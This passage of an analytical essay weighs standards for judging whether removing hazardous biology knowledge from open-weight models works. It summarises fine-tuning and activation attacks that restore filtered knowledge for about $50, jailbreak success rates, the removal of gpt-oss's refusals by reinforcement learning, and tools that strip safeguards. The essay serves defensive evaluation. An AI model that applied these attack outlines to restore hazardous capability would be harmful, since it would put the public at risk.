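The attacker pays once for data, then pays for each training run and for checking its result. Each run succeeds with probability $p$. The cost of checking is probably harder to estimate than the cost of training. Timm and colleagues used an automatic grader that missed about a quarter of the answers human reviewers judged successful, and they did not assess whether the answers were accurate. An attacker who plans to act on a model's answers about laboratory work needs to know whether they are right.

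### The filtering experiment

O'Brien and colleagues provide the most useful test of the budget standard for knowledge removal because they attacked their models for longer than earlier researchers had. They list ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to try to extract hazardous biology knowledge from language models. The longest attack in those papers ran for 3,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for O'Brien and colleagues.

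They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, and every model received 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion were half web text and half a mix of academic papers, encyclopedia articles and practice at following instructions. One model trained on unfiltered text. The others trained on filtered text, some of it repeated to keep the number of tokens the same. Because everything else was held equal, any large difference in the scores should come from the filter. All the pretraining ran under a $476,000 computing contract.

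For the word search, a language model picked out specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the hazardous subject. The search used 6,178 of these terms, which were more common in those papers than in general biology. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 labelled documents.

The filter took less than 1% as many arithmetic operations as training one model, but nearly a fifth as much GPU time. Filtering more than 400 million documents took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, while pretraining one model took about 15,600. The word search ran on ordinary processors, which may explain some of the gap between the two ratios. The added time is modest for a developer who trains several models on the same text, because the text has to be filtered only once.

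The table gives the scores before any attack. The "strong" filter is the strict version without the classifier. The "weak" filter used the classifier only to rescue documents in the final mixture.

| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Questions that models could not guess from the options | Each answer rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
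| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Filtering lowered the model's score on the hardest version of the test to the level of guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. But the unfiltered model had scored only 11 points above guessing. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that anyone can download for free, scores 46.3% on that version, so an attacker who fully undid the filtering would still have a lower-scoring model. The experiment measures the cost of regaining a low level of knowledge, and regaining more would presumably cost more.

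For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied two post-training safeguards to the unfiltered model: circuit breaking alone, and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. They left out TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, because it was expensive and delicate and had done poorly in outside tests.

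### What the attack recovered

The attack made two passes through WMDP's 24,453 papers on the hazardous subject, about 305 million tokens in all. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times against each model and plotted the average. The average is a fair summary of the experiment, but a real attacker would keep only the best of the four resulting models.

The post-training safeguards failed early. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also broke the safeguard, so an attacker could undo it without hazardous data, and a business could undo it by accident while fine-tuning the model for an innocent purpose. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject did not change when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the same articles.

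Accounts differ on how well the filtered models performed under the main attack. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, which suggests that the attack had succeeded by the end. But O'Brien and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report in their blog post that although every model improved, the filtered ones were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. O'Brien, the lead author, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that they were "still well below the no-filtering baseline" after 300 million tokens.

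Their account deserves more weight because they had the results. It means that 10,000 steps produced a partial recovery, and that a full recovery by the same method would take an unknown number of additional steps. They call a model tamper-resistant if its score after the attack stays below the unfiltered model's. This definition is lenient, because a model scoring one point lower would qualify. The size of the remaining gap at each stage of the attack would be more useful to a funder.

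Filtering did worse when O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' activations, rather than their weights, as the models answered. Multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but not when the model had to rate each answer separately, so the researchers suspect that the attack taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The filtered models could also use hazardous information in the prompt. Recovery cost does not measure this risk.

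### What the attack cost

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, estimate the attack's cost in dollars. They treat the 17 hours it ran on two H200 GPUs as the total for all four runs, so one run that updates every weight takes close to 10 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, the attack costs about $50.

O'Brien's wording could also mean 17 hours for each run, which would make the cost $170. A rough calculation supports the lower figure. During pretraining, O'Brien's models took about 8.32 operations per weight per token, and each GPU performed $5.58 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. At that speed, the attack takes

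$$\frac{8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8})}{5.58 \times 10^{14}} \approx 31{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 8.7 hours on one GPU. Those GPUs were H100s, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as H200s.

Whether the true figure is $50 or $170 matters little, because anyone with a credit card could pay either. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run thousands more at very little extra cost.

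O'Brien and colleagues hope that the difficulty of getting data will hold attackers back. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, and from this O'Brien and colleagues infer that good training text might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert time. That estimate is probably too high, because the $200,000 also paid for thousands of exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and covered cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology. The biology papers also came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. However, WMDP is a harmless stand-in, and text on the dangerous material itself may be much harder to find. Filtering also produces a collection of removed documents that could save an attacker much of the work of finding data, and O'Brien and colleagues did not release theirs, as a precaution.

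The next table totals the attacker's costs under three sets of assumptions. It uses $20,000 as an example of "tens of thousands" and assumes that an attacker without the right settings needs eight runs to find them.

| The attacker's situation | Computing | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the data and the right settings | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Has the data, needs eight runs | $400 | $0 | $400 |
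| Has neither | $400 | $20,000 | $20,400 |

Timm and colleagues rate protection as weak if a jailbreak costs less than $500 and strong if it costs more than $5,000. By those bands, the same filtered model offers weak protection against someone who already has the data and strong protection against someone who doesn't. In the last row, the data cost is based on a guess, and it makes up 98% of the total. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects what an attacker gains from training on it. The blog post accordingly expresses only a hope that filtering is enough against "data-scarce actors".

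The $50 figure also depends on the strength of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might recover more knowledge from their models, and *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) has since tested a different attack on two of those models.

### Passing one standard and failing the other

O'Brien's filtered models are close to never-trained baselines. They saw none of the hazardous text except the documents that slipped past the filter, so their recovery ratio is about 1 almost by definition. No unlearning method could do better by deleting knowledge. Yet an attacker who has the data can start restoring the knowledge for $50, so filtering meets the never-trained standard but fails the budget standard for nearly any attacker worth worrying about.

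The gap is even clearer with a smaller model. *DETER* (2026) removes medical knowledge and counts the fine-tuning tokens a model needs to reach parity on medical text. A filtered model with about 1 billion weights needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. By the arithmetic above, a GPU can train on that many tokens in a few seconds. The measure is the model's error in predicting medical text, which is far from useful medical ability, and the researchers chose the fastest of many settings. Even so, an attacker could repeat the run hundreds of times for a few dollars.

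Maiwald and colleagues find the same pattern in models of proteins, where undoing the filter on the largest model costs about $80.

When a model that never saw the material is this cheap to teach, raising the attacker's cost means making a model harder to teach than that one. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training filtered models on documents full of false information about biological threats. The documents slowed relearning slightly on one kind of test, but on other tests they raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the topic to exploit patterns in the test. *DETER* expresses each model's resistance as a multiple of the filtered model's, so a score above 1 means more protection than filtering alone provides.

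Before paying for a new method of removing a subject from a model, a funder can pay someone to teach that subject, by fine-tuning, to a model that was never trained on it, and record the cost. If the cost is $400 and the funder is worried about attackers with $10,000, better removal will not help, and the grant should go to making models harder to teach or to another defence. If the cost is $1 million, even a fairly imperfect removal method may be worth having.

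### Which attacker, and in which year

The budget standard cannot be applied until somebody specifies the attacker's budget. A student with a credit card, a criminal group and a government laboratory differ by many orders of magnitude in what they can spend, and none of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested would be a serious obstacle to a government. A funder might reasonably decide to stop only the poorest attackers, but, as the invented safety case shows, those attackers may account for little of the harm. A developer could also pass the test by choosing a weak attacker. As with the filter for the never-trained baseline, the funder should fix the budget before seeing any results.

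Computing also gets cheaper, while published weights stay published. O'Brien and colleagues mention falling GPU prices as one reason why groups outside the large companies can now study pretraining, and the same prices help attackers. If the cost of an attack halves every $h$ years, a recovery cost $C$ stays above a budget $B$ for

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{C}{B}$$

years. A recovery cost of $8,000 is eight times an attacker's budget of $1,000, so it lasts for three halvings. If prices halve every two years, that is six years. An attack that costs $1,200 against the same budget would stay out of reach for about six months. The formula suits computing best. Wages for experts don't fall in the same way, and a dataset costs nothing once somebody has posted it. A recovery cost should therefore come with a date and a breakdown, since a safeguard that relies on scarce data can fail overnight while one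 that relies on computing wears away slowly.

Skill is even harder to price. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may currently lack the ability to fine-tune a language model. For them, the price of a GPU-hour is irrelevant. Once they have the ability, or a program that replaces it, the remaining steps are nearly free. An attacker may therefore face a single obstacle that either stops them or doesn't, whereas a cost in dollars suggests that the difficulty increases gradually.

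The jailbreak tests give some idea of how much skill helps an attacker. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 that their experts had put together. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the experts'. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Expertise made the search about 12 times as productive on Grok and 26 times on Gemini, so a novice would need far more effort than a professional to break the same safeguard. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak against the two models that resisted. Nobody has run the equivalent comparison for relearning attacks, with novices and specialists working on the same filtered model under the same budget.

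## The cost of learning from scratch as the standard

Under the learning-from-scratch standard, knowledge removal is good enough if restoring the knowledge costs about as much as training a model from random weights until it has the capability. The threshold is the cost of building the capability if no released model existed, rather than a guess at the attacker's budget.

The best argument for using the cost of learning from scratch as the standard is that the same recovery cost can mean very different risks in models of different sizes. Suppose that restoring a hazardous subject costs $20,000 in each of two released models, and that the first cost $100,000 to train and the second $50 million. Anyone with $100,000 could have built the first model, so its release helps only people who have between $20,000 and $100,000. The second release helps everyone with between $20,000 and $50 million,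 and nearly all of them would otherwise have no way to get the capability. The two models look equally safe under the budget standard, but the second release adds far more risk.

The cost of starting over is also the most that any defence built into released weights can make an attacker spend, because the attacker can always discard the weights. A developer who reaches this limit has given attackers no help by publishing the model. Cheaper GPUs reduce both the cost of recovery and the cost of starting over, so a comparison between the two should stay useful for longer than a figure in dollars.

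*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) is an early statement of this goal. It proposes making a model so hard to fine-tune for a harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch, while keeping it useful for other tasks. An adversary with little data should need as many examples as they would to train a model with random weights. With plentiful data, even a model with random weights may eventually learn the task, so the defence has to remove the released model's main remaining advantage, which is that it learns faster.

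### The from-scratch share

The from-scratch share is the computing an attacker needs to restore the knowledge, divided by the computing needed to reach the same level from random weights:

$$S(L) = \frac{F_{\text{treated}}(L)}{F_{\text{scratch}}(L)}$$

This share is easy to confuse with the recovery ratio, which has the same numerator when both count only computing. The recovery ratio divides by the cost of teaching the subject to the never-trained baseline, a model that already reads English and knows general science. The share's denominator also includes the cost of learning English and general science. If an attack costs $300, teaching the baseline costs $400 and training from random weights costs $100,000, the recovery ratio is 0.75 and the share is 0.3%. Both figures are correct, but a reader could conclude from the first that removal nearly worked and from the second that the attacker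 got almost everything for free.

The share was below 0.5% in two published attacks. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their attack, which is 0.055% of the 550 billion they used in pretraining. Tokens are a fair measure of computing here because updating every weight takes about as much arithmetic per token in fine-tuning as in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained their protein models on about 315 billion tokens and report that the filtered ones recovered within the first 1.4 billion tokens of further training, or 0.44%, but their runs stopped at 1.31 billion, or 0.42%.

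| | Filtered language model | Largest filtered protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Attack tokens | 305 million | 0.79 to 1.31 billion |
| Share | 0.055% | 0.25% to 0.42% |
| Recovery | Partial | Full |
| Computing cost of the attack | About $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Computing cost of the training run | About $78,000 | About $19,000 |

The last row is based on the GPU prices Maiwald and colleagues used. O'Brien's pretraining took about 15,600 GPU-hours, at $5 each. The protein model's pretraining used 240 times as many tokens as the full attack, which cost at most $79.

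The protein figure covers a full recovery, but O'Brien's attack stopped before the filtered models had caught up, so a full recovery of those models would have a share above 0.055%. The table therefore doesn't show that filtering protected the protein model better.

The denominators are rough too. A developer's training run is not the cheapest way to get one capability, and someone who cared only about viral proteins might manage with a smaller model or fewer tokens, which would raise the share. But a group starting from nothing would also have to pay for engineers, data and failed runs, which would lower it. Neither study included a search for the cheapest route from random weights, so both shares could be far off, though only an error of more than a hundredfold would bring either near 100%.

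Even a perfect score might not be worth much. If recovering the removed knowledge from the protein model cost as much as training the model from scratch, anyone with about $19,000 for computing could still do it.

### A 7,000-fold loss of ability

The filtering result with the highest apparent recovery cost comes from Rathi and Radford. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web text. One series was trained on all the text, and the others on text with the medical material filtered out, either as whole documents or as single tokens. Token filtering used either masking or removal. Masking keeps medical tokens in the input as context but does not train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it.

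They measured how badly each model predicted medical articles and converted the result into an equivalent cut in training. They plotted the unfiltered models' error against the computing used to train them, then found the point on the line where an unfiltered model would do as badly as the filtered one. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical articles as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. After token removal, it did as poorly as one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing.

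Document filtering was less effective because medical text is scattered across many documents. The classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but about 77% contained some medical tokens, so the filter let most of those through.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. When answering ordinary health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were right at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on science questions outside biology and medicine.

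The factor of 7,000 is so large partly because error falls slowly as computing grows. If, for illustration, error is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.1, a model with 1.4 times the error matches one trained with 29 times less computing, and a model with 2.4 times the error matches one trained with about 6,300 times less. The true figure is also uncertain, because the 7,000-fold estimate seems to extrapolate well beyond the models in the series. If computing grows with the square of model size, as it does when developers scale text and weights together, the smallest model in the series used only about 900 times less computing than the largest.

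This doesn't mean an attacker must spend 7,000 times as much. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing would be bad at everything, including grammar. The filtered model is bad at little besides medicine, so the attacker only has to teach it medicine. Most pretraining tokens also cover other subjects, whereas an attacker can train on medical articles alone.

Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning each model on medical research articles until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They used the training settings that reached this point fastest and included a model treated with RMU for comparison. For models with 1.8 billion weights, RMU took the fewest tokens to undo. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many, token masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many.

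Token removal was more than 200 times as effective as document filtering when judged by lost ability (7,000 against 30), but only about 9 times as effective when judged by relearning (13 against 1.5). RMU shows even more clearly that lost ability can be a misleading measure. Before the attack, the RMU model's error on medical text was about three times that of the token-removal model, so it appeared to have lost the most knowledge. Its error then fell steeply within a couple of steps of the attack.

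Token removal is the best of these methods, and its 13-fold gain over unlearning is worthwhile. But larger models lost more ability while needing a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover it. A funder would be badly misled by reading "7,000× compute slowdown", which describes the lost ability, as a recovery cost.

### A gap of 270 to 1,400 times

In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem, in which attackers retrain a chat model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Their attacks took 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours on models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They compared this with three projects in which developers taught a model to follow instructions, which took 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. They concluded that "training from scratch" takes roughly 270 to 1,400 times as many GPU-hours as the attack, and that this explains why malicious users would rather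 tamper with a finished model.

Those figures work out to shares of 0.07% to 0.37%, similar to the two examples above, but the similarity is a coincidence. Instruction tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the comparison leaves out pretraining, by far the larger expense. Nobody had removed any knowledge from the models either, so the attack only had to get them to use the knowledge they still had.

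The top of the range is also less reliable than the bottom. It comes from a 13-billion-weight model trained on an older type of GPU, while the attacks ran on newer ones. The closest match in size, between two 8-billion-weight models, gives the figure of about 270. Feng and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that removing refusals takes little compute, but it doesn't measure how much compute it takes to restore missing knowledge.

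### What the attacker inherits

The strongest objection to the learning-from-scratch standard is that removing knowledge may never get a model close to it. The two definitions combine into

$$S(L) = R(L) \times \frac{F_{\text{baseline}}(L)}{F_{\text{scratch}}(L)}$$

where $R(L)$ is the recovery ratio for computing alone. Perfect removal brings $R$ to 1 and does nothing to the fraction on the right. That fraction is small because the developer has already paid to teach the model language and general science, and anyone who downloads the weights inherits both. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) made the general point that fine-tuning takes orders of magnitude less computing, data and expertise than pretraining. O'Brien's filtered models are close to never-trained baselines, so the low share in their case has little to do with poor removal.

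The size of the removed subject gives a rough idea of how large the share could be. Viral proteins make up 0.878% of the sequences in Maiwald and colleagues' full collection. If they are of average length, they account for about 2.8 billion of the 315 billion tokens used to train the unfiltered model. An attacker who repeated all of that training on a filtered model would reach a share of about 0.9%, and the actual attack needed less than half as much. Learning a subject last could in principle take more training than learning it alongside everything else, but it took less in this case.

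The same reasoning gives a higher ceiling for O'Brien's strictest filter, which dropped 8.42% of pretraining documents. But many of those documents were harmless, and an attacker has no reason to restore them. A 10% share would mean 55 billion tokens of further training, about 180 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used.

A developer could bring the attacker's recovery cost closer to the cost of learning from scratch by removing more knowledge, such as all of biology instead of only the hazardous part. But that would also make the model less useful to students and doctors. *Self-Destructing Models* describes an ideal model that learns the harmful task no more efficiently than a randomly initialized model would. This is hard to achieve while keeping the model useful, because a language model that can read a biology textbook already has most of what it needs to learn from a virology paper.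 The ideal seems more achievable for a harmful task that shares little with the useful ones.

Methods that make fine-tuning itself harder might do better, since they can push the recovery ratio above 1, but inherited ability limits them too. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a defence that replaces certain blocks in each layer so that the model resists later training. The paper predicts the least resistance on sorting text by sentiment, because a pretrained model already computes features that largely separate the two classes, so an attacker needs to adapt little more than the output layer. This prediction is about an easy task and offers little direct evidence about virology, but it suggests that a lock will be weakest where a hazardous skill is mostly a new use of things the model already knows.

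Supporters of the standard could set the pass mark below 100%. Even a low share of the training cost can be a serious obstacle if the model was expensive enough to train. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could add filtered material back for trusted users fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find the same work quite expensive. A share of 0.1% on a $100 million training run is $100,000, which is a minor expense for the developer but more than most individuals can spend. On the $19,000 protein model, the same share is $19. A funder who sets the pass mark as a share therefore has to multiply it by the training cost and compare the result with an attacker's budget to learn whom it would stop.

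## The attacker's cheapest alternative as the standard

A high recovery cost does not protect anyone if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere for less. The cheapest-alternative standard therefore compares recovery cost with the cost of the attacker's cheapest other option.

The case for this standard is simple. An attacker wants help with a pathogen and doesn't care which model provides it. Removal therefore protects only up to the price of the next route, and money spent on pushing recovery cost beyond that price buys no safety. For a stated level of help $L$,

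$$C_{\text{effective}}(L) = \min\{C_{\text{recovery}}(L),\; C_{\text{alternative}}(L)\}$$

where $C_{\text{alternative}}$ is the price of the cheapest route that doesn't involve restoring the treated model.

The table applies the formula to the 1,000 invented people from the earlier safety case, of whom 400 can spend at least $2,000 and 100 can spend at least $50,000.

| Recovery cost | Effective cost if the alternative costs $200 | People who can pay | Effective cost if the alternative costs $3,000 | People who can pay |
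|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $200 | 400 | $500 | 400 |
| $5,000 | $200 | 400 | $3,000 | 100 |
| $50,000 | $200 | 400 | $3,000 | 100 |

Raising the recovery cost from $500 to $5,000 changes nothing if the attacker has a $200 alternative. If the cheapest alternative costs $3,000, the same increase shuts out 300 people, but a further tenfold increase shuts out no one else because the alternative is already cheaper than recovery.

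O'Brien's filtered models fail this test because the free Llama 3.1 8B Instruct outscores even their unfiltered model. Filtering those particular models therefore protected nobody, though the experiment is no less informative about filtering.

### Marginal risk and the release of gpt-oss

The same reasoning appears in debates over publishing model weights, where it is called marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, books and search engines. O'Brien and colleagues relied on it when they published their own models, noting that these were less capable than other open-weight models.

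OpenAI used this standard for a much larger release in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

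The researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward as the model attempts tasks. Rewarding it for answering harmful requests brought its refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist tasks and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking puzzles from competitions.

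*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
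|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

OpenAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four other biology tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The cybersecurity training barely helped. The model stayed below o3 on the hardest puzzles, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints.

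The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that OpenAI asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI thought this unlikely because another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release.

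Only the second question concerns the attacker's alternatives, and Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on it alone. Suppose the best open model scores 50% on a test of how well it helps with dangerous tasks, and each new release scores two points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after 15 releases the best open model scores 80%.

The comparison with other open models was also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the malicious training. They acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with the other models. It probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so the error favours caution about the release. But anyone using these scores to estimate the cost of an attacker's alternatives would underrate the other models.

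OpenAI had also filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see what this achieved, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, after training both to stop refusing. The two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology, but they did not test this. They also say that adding back the filtered documents might help. The simpler explanation for the similar performance is that half of a large body of text is enough to teach most of what is in it. On this evidence, an attacker with a lightly filtered model would have no reason to look for an alternative.

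### Open models since gpt-oss

Attackers now have better alternatives. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Moonshot is judging its own product, and the lead it claims is in software.

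Some independent evidence on biology comes from Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND. After testing several open-weight models with her team, she described their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". She didn't name the models or give the cost, so we can't take a figure for the formula from her account.

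Other evidence suggests the figure is close to zero. The maker of the free tool that stripped Llama 3.3 told the Financial Times, in a story republished by The Irish Times, that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and got past the protections of every one. Many attackers can skip this step. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to figures from the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

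Closed models can be cheap alternatives too. If Grok 4.5, which Timm and colleagues found cheap to jailbreak, gives the same help with cybersecurity as an open model, there is little point in making the open model's removed knowledge cost $10,000 to restore. In biology, where they found no universal jailbreak for any closed model, an open model is probably the cheaper route.

A cheap model may not provide useful help, however. Tech Against Terrorism scored models on whether they gave what was asked for, without checking whether a person could act on the answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to measuring useful help by multiplying a model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of harmful requests it answers. For example, a model with 70% accuracy that answers 5% of such requests scores 0.035, and if an attacker raises the share to 95%, it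 scores 0.665. The safety gap is the difference between these scores. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, the gap grew with model size.

This compares alternatives better than looking at published models with their refusals intact. But the accuracy figure includes lucky guesses, so a model that knew nothing and answered every question would score 0.25. The figure also doesn't measure whether anyone could use the answers in a laboratory.

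Guerra gives a reason to think that serious help is still hard to get. She told Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" in AI biology. This is compatible with her finding about open models, which could match frontier models even if neither kind could guide someone through an attack. She also points out that information is one small step, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it.

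The value of removal therefore depends heavily on the level of help $L$. Facts in a virology textbook are almost free, so removing them from one more model does nothing. For a level of help that no published model can give, the attacker's cheapest alternative might be hiring an expert. Removal is worth the most in the first open model that would otherwise reach that level.

Developers might not notice when they have built that model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four approaches to testing open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

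### Supplying the facts in the prompt

An attacker can also leave the treated model unchanged and give it the missing facts as needed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on WMDP's hazardous biology subject. An expert should have been able to answer them from memory, while anyone else would find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract.

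The filtered models did well on the open-book version because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking helped filtered models resist giving the right answer even when it was in the prompt. But no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book test.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model probably adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the information could do so without the model. This is a fair answer for their own test, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.

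This argument is less convincing for a more capable model, which could search through many papers, identify the relevant ones and explain how they fit together. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their biology version of gpt-oss to the browser and the removal of refusals. The browser gave the model access to text that a person could also have read, yet the model's scores went up. This doesn't show that a person using the model would have done better than a person using a search engine, which is the comparison that matters. Nobody has published that comparison for a filtered model.

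Retrieval also weakens the argument that scarce data will protect filtered models. Restoring a model's knowledge of the whole subject takes a large collection of papers, but an attacker with a particular question may need only a few and can skip the training. If finding and cleaning the full collection costs $20,000 and finding the five relevant papers costs $100, an answer effectively costs about $100, regardless of the cost of relearning. Controls on hazardous data would make both the full collection and the few relevant papers more expensive to obtain.

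A company that keeps its weights private can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use biology for trusted users and give everyone else the filtered model alone.

### If every developer reasons this way

The standard has a serious flaw when developers use it to decide whether to remove knowledge. Suppose four developers are each about to publish a model that gives the same dangerous help. Restoring or unlocking any of the four costs an attacker $50, and removal would raise the cost for a model to $10,000. The attacker chooses the cheapest of the four:

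$$C_{\text{effective}} = \min(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4)$$

The attacker's cost stays at $50 unless all four developers remove the knowledge, in which case it rises to $10,000. Each developer can correctly say that removing the knowledge from its own model would achieve nothing while another model remains untreated, so none of them does it. The cheap alternative each developer points to exists only because the others reasoned the same way.

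The argument doesn't apply to already published models. Nobody can recall their weights, so developers can't raise the low cost of getting the help those models already give. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it cited the difficulty of intervening after release as a reason to put more weight on marginal risk. But the same difficulty means that each untreated model remains an alternative for every later attacker. The developers' joint decision matters for the next level of capability, where no untreated model exists yet.

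An untreated model gives attackers an alternative to another developer's treated model, and it may also make the treated model cheaper to attack. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the skill needed to fine-tune a model is a fragile barrier, because AI companies are trying to build systems that automate AI research. Once an attacker can use an untreated model as an agent to do the engineering, the remaining obstacle is mostly cost.

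### How many developers have to take part

Supporters of removal can reply that it can be worthwhile when several developers adopt it, and that a funder should judge a method on that basis. A funder differs from the four developers because one grant can produce a method that all of them use. Only developers whose models reach the dangerous level need to take part, and they are fewer than those who publish models.

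Even so, getting all four developers to adopt removal is hard. If each has an 80% chance of adopting it, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. A law or an industry standard could link their decisions, so that a 50% chance that the rule passes would mean roughly a 50% chance that everyone complies. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for standards of this kind, with clear thresholds for open release.

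A national rule would probably not be enough. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including safeguards for open models, and warns that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. For example, an agreement among American companies would not bind Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing in part that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not join them, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Knowledge removal would restrict developers less than a ban, since they could still publish their models. But a developer that removes virology knowledge may lose some customers in medicine to one that doesn't, so each has a reason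 to wait for the others to go first.

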